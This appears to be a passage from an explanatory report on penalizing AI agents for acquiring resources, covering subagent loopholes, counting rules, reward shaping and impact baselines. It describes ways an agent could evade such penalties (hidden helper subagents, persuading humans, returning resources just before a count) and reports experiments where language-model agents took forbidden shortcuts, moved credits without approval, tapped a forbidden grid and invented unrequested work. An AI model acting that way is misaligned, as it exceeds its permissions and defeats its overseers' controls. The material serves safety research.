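All these penalties depend on a record of what the agent holds, and the agent may be able to keep resources off that record. Suppose it writes a helper program that takes the 90 machines, does the job in an hour and keeps them. The agent's record shows no machines, so with γ at 0.9 and λ at 0.2 it scores 50, compared with 32.8 for FAST and 32 for taking the machines itself. The helper has no penalty of its own, so nothing in this setup discourages it from taking 900 machines instead of 90.

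Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, argues that such helpers, called subagents, can undermine many penalties on an agent's impact. One is attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in how well the agent could achieve various goals. Roughly, the argument is that such a penalty measures only what the agent itself could do. The agent can therefore build a subagent that shares its goal and holds the agent's own abilities at whatever level keeps the penalty low, restricting the agent if necessary. The penalty stays near zero while the subagent pursues the goal without limits.

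Naiff and Goel add two conditions. The agent must not control the subagent once it starts to act, since the subagent's actions would then count as the agent's own. Creating the subagent must also not trigger the penalty, so the agent can't make the subagent too restricted. They consider both conditions easy to meet.

They also report that an agent can use a subagent to get round a penalty on gaining ability, but not a penalty on losing it. The agent and its subagent together can always do at least as much as the agent alone, so measuring the agent alone gives a lower limit on what the pair can do. That is enough for a designer who wants the agent to keep at least 10 working machines, because when the agent's ledger shows 10, the pair has 10 or more. It is not enough to make sure that the agent has no more than 10, because the subagent could have any number of machines that aren't in the agent's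 ledger.

This trick works against acquisition penalties but not against penalties on losing ability. The latter are not a substitute, however, because, as Naiff and Goel point out, a sufficiently powerful agent could take drastic actions and still keep its ability to reach a wide range of outcomes.

Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, replied by changing the penalty. His earlier versions measured the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, such as remaining switched on, and he agreed that a clever agent could game these. For example, it could build a machine that limits the agent's ability to stay switched on whenever the agent tries to, while the agent gains power to do everything else. The revised version penalizes the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. Turner argued that an agent could not hide an increase in that ability without giving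 up what it wanted.

Armstrong was not persuaded, because the penalty compares the agent's own actions with doing nothing. The subagent only has to cripple the agent until all its actions are equally useless, and can then pursue the main goal without restraint. Armstrong also argued that subagents are one example of a wider problem: the agent gains from anything that restricts its future choices, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. Turner conceded that this incentive was probably one of the main remaining problems, and thought it somewhat more likely than not that there was no clean solution. He still doubted that building an all-powerful subagent would be the easiest way for an agent to lower its penalty.

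A designer who simply counts machines can't use Turner's revision. The agent loses nothing by no longer having machines recorded as its own if the helper's machines do the same work.

The designer could instead count every machine that changes hands because of the agent, whoever ends up with it. Naiff and Goel note that the existence of a subagent makes no difference when a penalty measures the state of the world instead of the agent's own abilities. All 90 of the helper's machines would then count.

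Whether the penalty counts machines taken by a helper that the agent started depends on the baseline, the state of the world with which the designer compares the outcome. If the designer compares each action with the agent doing nothing from then on, the penalty doesn't count machines taken by a helper that is already running, because the helper would take them in both cases. If the designer compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted, the penalty counts them, but the designer has to estimate what that world would have been like.

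### Ownership, access and influence

An agent doesn't own most of the things it can use. An agent with a cloud computing account might own no machines and still be able to start 1,000 within minutes. If the designer is worried about capacity, those 1,000 machines matter more than 10 old ones that the agent legally owns.

If the penalty counts access, it applies when the agent receives the password, and using the machines afterwards adds nothing. If the designer gives the agent the account at the start, the penalty will never apply to those machines. The designer also has to decide how easily the agent must be able to get something before it counts as access. Anyone with money and an internet connection can rent machines, so a broad definition would count nearly every machine on the market, and an agent that has rented 90 would receive almost the same penalty as one that has rented none.

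An agent could also gain access to resources through people. Naiff and Goel observe that it could persuade a human to do what it wants instead of building a subagent. The human would then hold the machines legitimately, and no one would have handed over a password. A designer could try to count this influence too, but there is no way to measure how likely someone is to agree to a request.

Computer security offers a more practical approach called least privilege, in which every user gets only the permissions that their task requires. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, a test of whether AI agents seek power, build their measurements around it. They define the minimum resources and permissions that each task requires, and look for any excess above that minimum. A penalty based on this idea would leave the agent free to take what the job needs:

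penalty at each step = λ × max(access − access needed, 0)

The hard part is deciding what the job needs. In the example with three plans, the agent finishes on time under FAST with no extra machines, so by that standard all 90 are excess. But a designer who cares about energy might say that the agent needs them to avoid wasting fuel. Azarm and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a language model as a judge, because it tended to flag too many actions as excessive. They revised its instructions to tell it not to flag unneeded administrator privileges where using them is standard practice.

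### What language-model agents take

Whether an acquisition penalty is worth having depends partly on how often agents take more than they need. *SysAdmin*, published in July 2026, had agents act as system administrators on a Linux machine inside a sealed test environment. Each run was a single conversation with 10 tasks, such as configuring a server or finding the process that used the most computing time. Extra access might have helped, but no task required it.

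Azarm and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, under four conditions. Some agents were warned that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests, some were told that reviewers would look for shortcuts, some received both messages and some received neither. With 10 runs of each combination, there were 2,800 tasks in total.

The judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of them, or 1.82%. Two human annotators reviewed all 51 and overruled the judge on 11, which leaves 40 tasks, or about 1.4%. The termination warning didn't raise the rate, which was 1% with the warning alone and 2% with neither message. To check that the judge could recognize power-seeking, the researchers explicitly told one model to acquire more privileges and persist despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

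Resource acquisition was one of five categories and covered hoarding, unnecessary data collection and scanning the network. Its average score was 0.87% of the maximum, compared with 2.38% for unauthorized changes to the environment. The two categories can overlap. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished its task, invented another, and installed two software packages for it. The judge counted this as a change to the environment because the packages served a larger piece of unrequested work. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of those that took five or fewer.

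The low overall rate is reassuring about routine administration, with some reservations. The annotators checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed and assumed the rest were fine. The runs were also only ten tasks long, so the agents had less use for a stockpile. Stronger models have since replaced several of those tested.

Agents take more resources when they can't finish the job otherwise. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Two of the tasks concern resources most directly. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud credits, and the agent can move some from another team without the required approval from the finance department. In the other, the agent can meet a deadline by submitting a computing job under an account it isn't supposed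 to use.

Across all seven tasks, the agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. The rules allowed it in a few of these cases. Three tasks, including moving the credits but not borrowing the account, produced 73 of the 86 cases. When the official route was open and the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took it in 4 of 210 attempts. When the researchers blocked the official route, this rose to 37 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference.

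Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases in which a model took the shortcut, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. In one pair of attempts at the credits task, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, both first made the savings that the rules allowed and were still 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 transferred the credits and said that the finance department would sort it out afterwards.

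When the rules allowed the shortcut, the agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task. This is some evidence that agents take things because they are useful. If so, a penalty could reduce how much they take by making it less worthwhile. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues didn't test penalties, but they tested reminders on the two Gemini models in three tasks with the official route blocked. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts without a reminder. This fell to 4 of 18 with a general reminder of the policy, and also to 4 of 18 with each of two alternatives, a specific rule and an approved way to report that they were stuck. Nine of these 12 cases were in the credits task, where a single command solved the agent's problem.

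A steady loss of resources also pushes agents to seek more. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) put four copies of the same model into a simulated 13-turn survival game. Each agent lost one unit of power per turn and shut down permanently if it ran out. It could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a power grid. Its instructions said that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that taking power from it was forbidden. In the scarcest version, each agent started with 10 units and needed 12.5 to last the game. The battery held exactly enough for all four to survive if they shared it equally.

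Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the 11 models, tapped the forbidden grid an average of 31.3 times per game in the scarce version and 19.7 times when each agent started with 30 units. Scarcity can't explain all of the tapping, because an agent with 30 units didn't need any more. Four copies of o4-mini that started with 30 units each gathered about 296 more units in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid. In one game, an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash called its 16 units "dangerously low" on turn 5, although they would have lasted until the end.

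These agents may have been stockpiling as insurance, but the instructions probably encouraged it by making survival the primary goal and telling the agents not to waste turns on negotiation. The models are also much older than those in the other two experiments. Still, the game illustrates how upkeep can lead to stockpiling. Under a consumption penalty, the upkeep on idle machines gives an agent a reason to return them, but an agent that itself needs upkeep to keep running has a reason to build up reserves.

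None of the three experiments subtracted a penalty for acquired resources from an agent's objective, so they show how often agents take things without such a penalty, not how well one would work. The closest was a feedback system that Mohammadi and Yavari added to their game. After an agent tapped the forbidden grid, the next description of its situation included a statement that it felt a strong sense of guilt. On its own, this message cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's forbidden taps in the scarce version from 36 per game to 8.8. But the message depended on where the power came from, not how much the agent had, so an agent could empty the shared battery or hold far more power than it needed without triggering it.

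The researchers also tried telling agents in advance that tapping the grid would make them feel guilty and that giving power to others would make them feel satisfied. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, this worked about as well as the full feedback system, which also rewarded cooperation with messages of satisfaction. For Qwen 2.5 72B, it worked much less well, with 20.8 taps per game compared with 6.9 under the full system. Some of the forewarned agents planned around the guilt by taking power first and giving some away later to make up for it.

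## Should a penalty count everything acquired, or only what is kept?

A penalty that counts every acquisition gives BORROW and KEEP the same score, although the BORROW agent returns its 90 machines after an hour and the KEEP agent keeps them. To treat the two plans differently, a designer has to count something else. Let S be the agent's extra stock, the number of acquired machines it still holds at a given moment. The table shows the three plans' scores under four ways of counting, over the same 10 hours as before.

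| Rule | What it counts | FAST | BORROW | KEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross acquisition | Every rise in S, with no deduction for falls | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Net acquisition | S at hour 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Peak extra stock | The highest value S reaches | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Holding charge | S multiplied by time, in machine-hours | 0 | 90 | 900 |

With a task reward of 50 and a weight of 0.2 per machine, the gross and peak rules give BORROW and KEEP 32 each. The net rule gives BORROW 50 and KEEP 32. A holding charge of 0.02 per machine-hour, which adds up to 0.2 for a machine held for all ten hours, gives BORROW 48.2 and KEEP 32. FAST scores 50 under every rule, so none of them ranks it below BORROW, even though it uses 50 more units of energy.

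Gross acquisition and peak stock are equal here only because the agent takes machines once. An agent that borrows and returns 10 machines nine times has a gross count of 90 and a peak of 10.

### Replacements, time steps and round trips

Suppose one of the agent's machines breaks down every hour, and the agent takes a replacement each time. After ten replacements, the gross count is 10, though the agent never has more working machines than it started with. An agent that takes ten extra machines at once and runs them all gets the same count.

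The gross count can also depend on how often the designer measures the agent's stock. Suppose the agent borrows a machine for five minutes out of every ten, starting just after the hour. Comparing the stock once an hour shows no acquisitions, but comparing it every five minutes shows six an hour. Splitting a time step into shorter ones can only raise the total or leave it unchanged, because it can reveal rises that a later fall would have cancelled. The holding charge doesn't have this problem, since it settles at half a machine-hour per hour as the steps get shorter.

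A more serious fault is that gross counting discourages the agent from returning anything it might need again. If a second job of the same size arrives at hour 5, an agent that returned its 90 machines has to take them again, bringing its gross count to 180, while an agent that kept them stays at 90. With λ at 0.2, an agent avoids 18 points of penalty by keeping the machines idle between jobs.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows how strongly counting gains without subtracting losses can affect a learning agent, though with a bonus instead of a penalty. Agents had to reach a goal on a small grid while seeing only nearby squares. In one condition, they received a bonus for every move that brought them closer to the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so they could collect bonuses indefinitely by going back and forth. None of the 20 agents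 trained this way learned the task, and in final tests they went round in loops in almost every episode. When agents also lost reward for moving away, based on the same measure of distance, they reached the goal in 97% of final tests on the easier of two mazes and 61% on the harder one.

A penalty reverses the incentive. The agent loses reward each time it borrows a machine and returns it, so it avoids doing both, and once it has taken a machine, the simplest way to do that is to keep it.

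Gross counting does have one advantage over rules with refunds, which is that the agent has no reason to undo its actions just to lower its penalty. (Penalties on other side effects can avoid this too, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found when they compared each action with doing nothing at that moment.)

### What an agent holds in between

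The net count at hour 10 has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't measure what the agent holds before then. An agent could take 900 machines at the start, use them for nine hours, and return them before the count. Its net acquisition would be 0, the same as under FAST, but its holding charge would be 8,100 machine-hours, nine times as much as under KEEP.

One remedy is to count once, at a moment the agent can't predict. If every moment in the 10 hours is equally likely, the expected count is the agent's average extra stock, which is 9 for BORROW, 90 for KEEP and 810 for the agent with 900 machines. Each figure is that agent's holding charge divided by ten. A designer who can't monitor the agent continuously could therefore use random inspections to apply a holding charge on average, as long as the agent gets no warning of them.

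A penalty on peak stock also covers the time in between, but once the agent has held 90 machines, holding any number up to 90 adds nothing to the penalty, so the penalty gives it no reason to return them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions generated by language models, describes a similar trade-off for bonuses. A bonus that an agent can earn only once doesn't accumulate through repetition, but it can still change which course of action the agent prefers. Similarly, a peak penalty applies only once to each new maximum. The designer also has to store that maximum, since it can't be determined from the present stock.

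The holding charge is the only one of the four that separates all three plans. Its weakness is that it treats numbers and time as interchangeable. Taking 5,400 machines for one minute counts as 90 machine-hours, the same as taking 90 for an hour. That is reasonable if the designer mainly wants to avoid depriving other people of machines. If the designer is more worried about what the agent could do at its most capable moment, peak stock is the better measure, or the designer can square the number of extra machines before multiplying by time.

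### Two net penalties that differ by a γ

Reinforcement learning agents usually receive their reward one step at a time, so a designer who wants a net count has to spread it over the steps. The obvious approach is to charge the agent for each rise in its stock and refund it for each fall. There are two ways to write this:

discounted difference: pₜ = γSₜ₊₁ − Sₜ

plain difference: pₜ = Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ

Without discounting, γ is 1 and both add up to the final stock minus the starting stock. With discounting, they have very different effects.

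Take the discounted difference. The agent's total multiplies the penalty at step t by γᵗ, which turns it into γᵗ⁺¹Sₜ₊₁ − γᵗSₜ. The positive part of each step's penalty is then equal to the negative part of the next step's, and the two cancel. After n steps, only the two ends of the sum are left:

total penalty = γⁿSₙ − S₀

Mathematicians call this telescoping. The starting stock S₀ is the same whatever the agent does. If there is some limit to how much the agent can hold, the other term, γⁿSₙ, shrinks towards 0. With γ at 0.9 and 90 machines, it is 31.4 after 10 steps and 0.002 after 100. Over an unlimited horizon, the penalty therefore adds the same constant to every plan and doesn't change which plan the agent chooses, however large the designer makes λ. This result requires the limit on holdings, because γⁿSₙ would grow if the agent could increase its stock by more than 11% a step forever.

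In the plain difference, the terms don't cancel exactly. Each stock Sₜ after the start appears twice, once as the next stock, with a factor of γᵗ⁻¹, and once as the present stock, with a factor of −γᵗ. What remains is γᵗ⁻¹ − γᵗ, or γᵗ(1 − γ)/γ. Over an unlimited horizon, this gives:

total penalty = −S₀ + ((1 − γ)/γ) × (γS₁ + γ²S₂ + γ³S₃ + …)

The sum in brackets is a discounted penalty for holding resources, so the plain difference penalizes the agent for how long it holds them, at a rate of (1 − γ)/γ per unit per step. When γ is 0.9, the rate is one ninth.

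As a check, suppose the agent starts with no extra stock, takes 90 machines in its first step, and either keeps them forever or returns them one step later.

| γ = 0.9, unlimited horizon | Discounted difference | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 90 machines forever | 81 − 81 = 0 | 90 |
| Return them after one step | 81 − 81 = 0 | 90 − 81 = 9 |

The plain difference penalizes the agent by 90 when it takes the machines and gives back 90 when it returns them. At this discount factor, 90 received one step later is worth only 81, so borrowing the machines for one step leaves the agent 9 worse off. With the discounted difference, the agent is penalized by 81 at the start and receives 9 at every later step while it holds the machines. Those later amounts are worth exactly 81 at the start, so they cancel the initial penalty.

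The plain difference has a drawback too, because the designer can't choose the holding rate separately from the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for keeping the machines forever is still 90, but the penalty for a one-step loan is only 0.9. Making the agent more patient therefore nearly removes the penalty for short loans. An explicit holding charge lets the designer set the rate directly.

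### Potential-based reward shaping

The discounted difference is well known in reinforcement learning, where designers use it because it doesn't change the best plan. An agent that gets a reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers often add small rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The danger is that the agent will collect the small rewards and neglect the task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping is safe. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews their theorem and later extensions. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

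F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The sum telescopes as before, and the set of best policies stays the same. If the designer sets Φ = −λS, the added reward is exactly the discounted-difference penalty. This invariance is useful for speeding up learning, but it means the penalty gives an optimal agent no reason to acquire less.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this form of shaping with a conservative force such as gravity, where the energy needed to move something depends on where it starts and ends but not on the route. A penalty that ignores the route is the same for a short loan as for a long one. The theorem also has a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, no other reward that depends only on the transition is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse still holds when the designer knows that some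 transitions are impossible, provided the agent's actions can determine which of the remaining ones occurs. A resource penalty meant to change the agent's plans therefore has to depart from the formula somewhere.

Designers can easily break the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy by leaving out the γ, perhaps without meaning to. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses rewards that don't enforce the discount correction, so it doesn't claim that they preserve the best policy. Omitting the γ is a risk in ordinary shaping, but in a resource penalty the omission penalizes agents for holding resources for a long time.

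The theorem is about the best policy, and an agent may behave differently for a while during training. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Eric Wiewiora that partly explains why. For some simple learning algorithms, shaping is equivalent to using Φ as the agent's initial estimate of each state's value. A discounted-difference penalty would then be equivalent to starting with low estimates for states with many machines, and the agent would gradually correct those estimates with experience. The penalty might discourage hoarding early in training and have no effect by the end.

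Khabibullaev and Dandekar found larger effects in some of their runs. The harder maze contained lava, which ended the episode with no reward. Following a standard convention, they set the potential to 0 when an agent reached the goal or stepped into the lava. Since the potential was negative everywhere else, stepping into the lava gave an immediate bonus. Halfway to the goal, this bonus was about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best ordinary step. Falling into lava was never the best plan over a whole episode, but with a potential based on straight-line distance, 53% of episodes ended that way during early training, compared with 23% without shaping.

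In a different condition, where the agents saw less of the grid, 3 of 10 never learned the easier maze and went round in loops. They received a small bonus at every step for having a negative potential, which corresponds to the 9 points a step in the deposit example. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether this bonus caused the failures by shifting the potential to turn the bonus into a small penalty. Two of 10 agents still failed, so the bonus can't fully explain the failures.

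### When the accounts close

With a fixed end, the discounted difference affects the agent's choices. As *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out, the last term depends on where the agent ends up, so maximizing the shaped reward is no longer the same as maximizing the original one. In the 10-hour example with γ at 0.9, the penalty is 31.4 for KEEP and 0 for BORROW.

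Some researchers have used this property deliberately. Naiff and Goel describe an impact measure based on the distance between the world and a baseline state. The penalty at each step is γ times the next distance minus the present one, so the total over an episode of n steps depends only on the final distance, discounted by γⁿ. Naiff and Goel credit the measure to *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022), which proved that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. In a range of grid worlds, that paper's penalties prevented side effects while letting the agents complete their tasks. An agent under such a penalty can move things out of its way as long as it puts them back, much as BORROW can use 90 machines for an hour without being penalized.

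If a resource penalty applies only to the final state, the agent can avoid it entirely by holding the machines until the last step and then returning them. The plain difference would charge 55.1 for this, because the refund arrives so late. The final-state charge also shrinks as the episode gets longer (KEEP's is down to 10.9 after 20 hours), so an agent that can postpone the end of the episode has a reason to do so. Dividing λ by γⁿ restores the full charge if the designer knows the length in advance, but this doesn't work for an agent that runs indefinitely.

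The remaining problem is the convention that affected the lava runs, which sets the potential to 0 at the end of an episode. Bahrpeyma notes that this is a standard way to make the theorem hold for tasks that finish. In a resource penalty, it means treating the agent's extra stock as 0 when the episode ends, whatever the agent still holds. KEEP then gets its whole deposit back at hour 10, so its total charge is 0. A designer who reuses ordinary shaping code for a resource penalty could easily cancel the penalty this way.

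### Adding consumption and acquisition together

Since a consumption penalty favours KEEP and a gross acquisition penalty favours FAST, a designer might penalize energy and machines together. Adding the energy consumed to the net number of machines acquired gives 100 for BORROW, 145 for KEEP and 150 for FAST. BORROW has the lowest penalty because it uses less energy than FAST and does not keep the machines it acquires.

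This ranking depends on the weights. If each machine still held at hour 10 counts as w units of energy, BORROW stays at 100 and FAST at 150, while KEEP scores 55 + 90w.

| Weight per machine, w | Lowest score | Middle | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | KEEP, 77.5 | BORROW, 100 | FAST, 150 |
| 1 | BORROW, 100 | KEEP, 145 | FAST, 150 |
| 2 | BORROW, 100 | FAST, 150 | KEEP, 235 |

KEEP is best at weights below 0.5 and falls behind FAST above about 1.06. Equal weighting is just below that second threshold.

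Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the ranking they produce depends on the units. If the designer measures energy in packs of ten units, the scores are 10 for BORROW, 15 for FAST and 95.5 for KEEP. In tenths of a unit, they are 640 for KEEP, 1,000 for BORROW and 1,500 for FAST. Each choice gives a different order, though the plans are the same. The designer has to decide how much energy a machine is worth and express both in a common unit.

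Prices are one way to do this. If the designer adds machine rent to the energy consumed, BORROW's total falls below KEEP's once the rent exceeds about 0.056 units of energy per machine-hour, the same threshold as before. FAST rents nothing, so it has the lowest total once the rent exceeds about 0.56. This version can favour any of the three plans, depending on the rent. Combining energy with the net count never favours FAST, because BORROW also has a net count of 0 and uses less energy. But market rents mostly reflect what machines are worth to other users, so a designer worried about what the agent could do with the machines might need a much higher rate.

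*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a way to reward personal AI agents that run for a long time. It measures the agent's operating costs, regular allocations and bonuses in compute credits. The main measure counts only the resources the agent consumes, because a credit is a claim on future computing and its cost arises when the agent spends it. Subtracting both the allocation and the later use of the same credit would count one cost twice. For cases where the agent receives real money, the paper also reports a version that subtracts allocations and bonuses as if they were cash.

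A net count avoids this double counting because it excludes what the agent has used up. In the ledger, an agent's net acquisition of a resource is A − B − C, where A is the amount it acquires, B the amount it returns, and C the amount it consumes. Adding consumption back with equal weight gives A − B, the amount the agent has taken and not returned. An agent that takes 100 units of fuel from someone else scores 100 whether it burns the fuel or stores it. This measure is sensible if the concern is what other people have lost.

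Adding net acquisition to consumption fails to penalize an agent for using up resources it already has. The energy in the three plans comes from the agent's own store, so nothing is acquired or returned, and A − B is 0. Each unit the agent burns adds 1 to its consumption and subtracts 1 from its net acquisition. If the designer applied the net count to energy as well as machines, energy would no longer affect the combined score, and FAST and BORROW would tie at 0. The scores of 100, 145 and 150 depend on counting net acquisition for machines only.

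The designer must also choose how heavily to weight the combined penalty against the task reward. Naiff and Goel suggest starting with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent completes its task. They warn that there may be no smooth transition from harmless inaction to useful work, and that people may not foresee some of the agent's long-term effects. This procedure can't correct a bad exchange rate between machines and energy. With a reward of 50 and each machine counted as one unit of energy, the agent starts to act when the overall weight drops below 0.5, and it chooses BORROW. If each machine counts as a quarter of a unit, the agent starts to act at about 0.65, and it chooses KEEP. In both cases the designer sees the agent finish the job at the highest weight that lets it act, but in the second case it also keeps 90 machines.

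## Does giving a resource back make it harmless to have taken it?

A penalty on what the agent keeps gives BORROW the same score as FAST, because the owner has all 90 machines back after an hour. But if the owner had its own work for the machines during that hour, it lost 90 machine-hours, and a customer may have missed a deadline as a result.

The agent was also far more capable during that hour. With 100 machines and its 200 units of energy, it could have done 150 units of work, compared with 20 on its own 10 machines. BORROW uses only 100 of those 150 units, but a designer who worries about misuse also cares about the rest. The results of misuse can outlast the loan. If the agent had used the machines to crack passwords, the passwords would still be compromised after it returned the machines.

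### Shutdown during a loan

Suppose the operators switch the agent off half an hour into BORROW, when half the work is done. The agent can no longer return the 90 machines, and if nobody else does before hour 10, the loan comes to 900 machine-hours instead of 90, the same as under KEEP. A shutdown at a random moment would interrupt the loan only one time in ten. But operators are more likely to switch an agent off when something looks wrong, as it may well when the agent has just taken 90 machines.

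One of Turner's requirements for impact penalties covers this situation: the penalty should be high for any plan that would have a large impact if someone disabled the agent partway through. One reason was that people may want to shut the agent down. Another was that a plan that is harmless only when complete can go badly wrong if a single step fails. For example, juggling bombs shouldn't count as low-impact just because the juggler is good. Turner later stopped endorsing his list of requirements as a way to grade penalties, but both reasons apply to an agent that borrows resources.

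A designer can meet this requirement by judging each step as if the agent will do nothing afterwards. The first step of BORROW then counts as taking 90 machines permanently. This gives the agent a reason to borrow fewer machines at a time. If it borrowed 10 machines for five hours, it would still finish on time, and a shutdown would leave 10 machines unreturned instead of 90.

The requirement also rules out some plans that people would want, such as those that begin with a high-impact step but have little impact overall. Turner listed as an open problem how to allow such plans while keeping the agent safe to switch off. In one of his small test worlds, an agent had to cross a dog's path to reach its goal. It put off crossing until near the end of its plan, when it would no longer be penalized for the possibility of stopping in the dog's way.

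### Three baselines

To judge whether a return undoes anything, the designer has to choose a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in this literature is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. Researchers mostly use three:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction throughout is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
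- Stepwise inaction is the world as it would be if the agent had behaved as it did until now, but had done nothing at the latest step.

The table shows the total penalty over 10 hours under each baseline. Each hour, the penalty is the number of machines the agent has above the baseline. In the first row, other people deliver 20 machines to the agent at the start.

| Case | Starting state | Inaction throughout | Stepwise inaction |
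|---|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts the 20 delivered machines | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| BORROW | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| KEEP | 900 | 900 | 90 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent can avoid the 200 only by refusing the delivery, even though it had nothing to do with the order. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that this baseline can penalize the agent even for the movement of a clock's hands. If the penalty counts losses as well as gains, the agent also has a reason to stop an owner from collecting machines that were there at the start.

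Researchers call this behaviour interference. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines it by setting the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty matters. If the agent can then score better than it would by following the default course of action, such as doing nothing, the penalty creates an incentive to interfere. Here the agent scores −200λ by doing nothing and 0 by refusing the delivery, so the starting-state baseline creates this incentive.

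The baseline of inaction throughout passes the test, because the 20 machines would have arrived even if the agent had done nothing. If the agent takes machines itself, the penalty under this baseline lasts for as long as the agent holds them, so the agent has a reason to return them.

Stepwise inaction works like the gross count of acquisitions. An hour after the agent takes the machines, doing nothing would still leave it with 100, so it gets no further penalty for keeping them and no credit for returning them.

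Stepwise inaction is easier to compute. Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika, explains in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) that it depends only on the previous state, whereas inaction throughout also depends on how long the agent has been running. To use inaction throughout after a year, the designer would need to estimate how many machines other people would have bought, sold or scrapped without the agent.

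### The sushi dish and the vase

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tested all three baselines in small grid worlds. In one of these, Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as quickly with or without knocking the dish off the belt, and the researchers wanted it to leave the dish alone.

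In Vase, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent receives 50 for taking it off. The researchers wanted the agent to remove the vase and then stay put. They were looking for offsetting, in which the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. An agent may have a reason to do this when the baseline is inaction throughout, because the vase breaks in that baseline and an intact vase therefore adds to the penalty at every remaining step.

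The researchers combined each baseline with three ways of measuring distance from it. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Relative reachability averages the agent's loss of ability to reach each possible state, and attainable utility measures changes in how well the agent could achieve various goals. They also varied whether distant states counted for less, and whether the penalty applied only to losses of ability or also to gains. For each combination, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300, kept the one that worked best, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

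| Baseline | Did the agent take the dish away? | Did the agent put the vase back? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes, except with unreachability | No |
| Inaction throughout | No | Yes, with most measures |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No |

The exception in Sushi is not much of a success for unreachability, because the agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and doesn't affect the agent's choices. In Vase, when the baseline was inaction throughout, the agent reliably avoided offsetting only if the measure ignored reversible changes. Since the agent could always put the vase back, removing it brought no penalty, and there was nothing to offset. With one other combination, the agent avoided offsetting some of the time, which the researchers attributed to incomplete learning.

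Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in similar worlds, where a pallet moving towards a person replaced the sushi. An agent with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. Agents whose baseline was inaction throughout left the pallet alone but put the vase back. Agents with the stepwise inaction baseline neither blocked the pallet nor put the vase back.

Krakovna and colleagues later confirmed that the choice of baseline affects interference. They rewarded an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi away in every episode, because sushi that someone has eaten can't be used in future tasks. When they rewarded it only for tasks that would have remained achievable anyway, it left the sushi alone. When a neural network estimated the values, adding the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

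These results show the direction of each penalty's effect on an agent, but not its size. The agent gives up no task reward by putting the vase back or moving the dish, so even a tiny penalty can determine what it does. Returning machines usually takes some effort. With a holding charge of 0.02 points per machine-hour, an agent that keeps 90 machines for nine more hours loses 16.2 points. If it would lose more than that by shipping them back, it will keep them.

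### When a designer wants the agent to undo something

Stepwise inaction does best in these experiments because it removes every incentive to offset. But people sometimes want an agent to offset the effects of its actions. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to open the front door to go to the store. If the robot leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the robot should close the door behind it.

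With stepwise inaction, the robot has no reason to close the door after opening it. Even if the designer predicts that the vase will break and penalizes the robot for it when it opens the door, the penalty is the same whether or not the robot closes the door afterwards, because once the door is open, the vase will break by default. With inaction throughout, the penalty compares the outcome with a house where the door stayed shut and the vase is intact, so the robot can lower its penalty by closing the door.

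Vika describes a more dangerous case, in which a self-driving car accelerates towards its destination and will keep moving at the same speed unless it brakes. A pedestrian is crossing ahead of it at a red light. Once the car has accelerated, it will hit the pedestrian by default, so stepwise inaction adds no penalty for the collision and would probably penalize the car for stopping.

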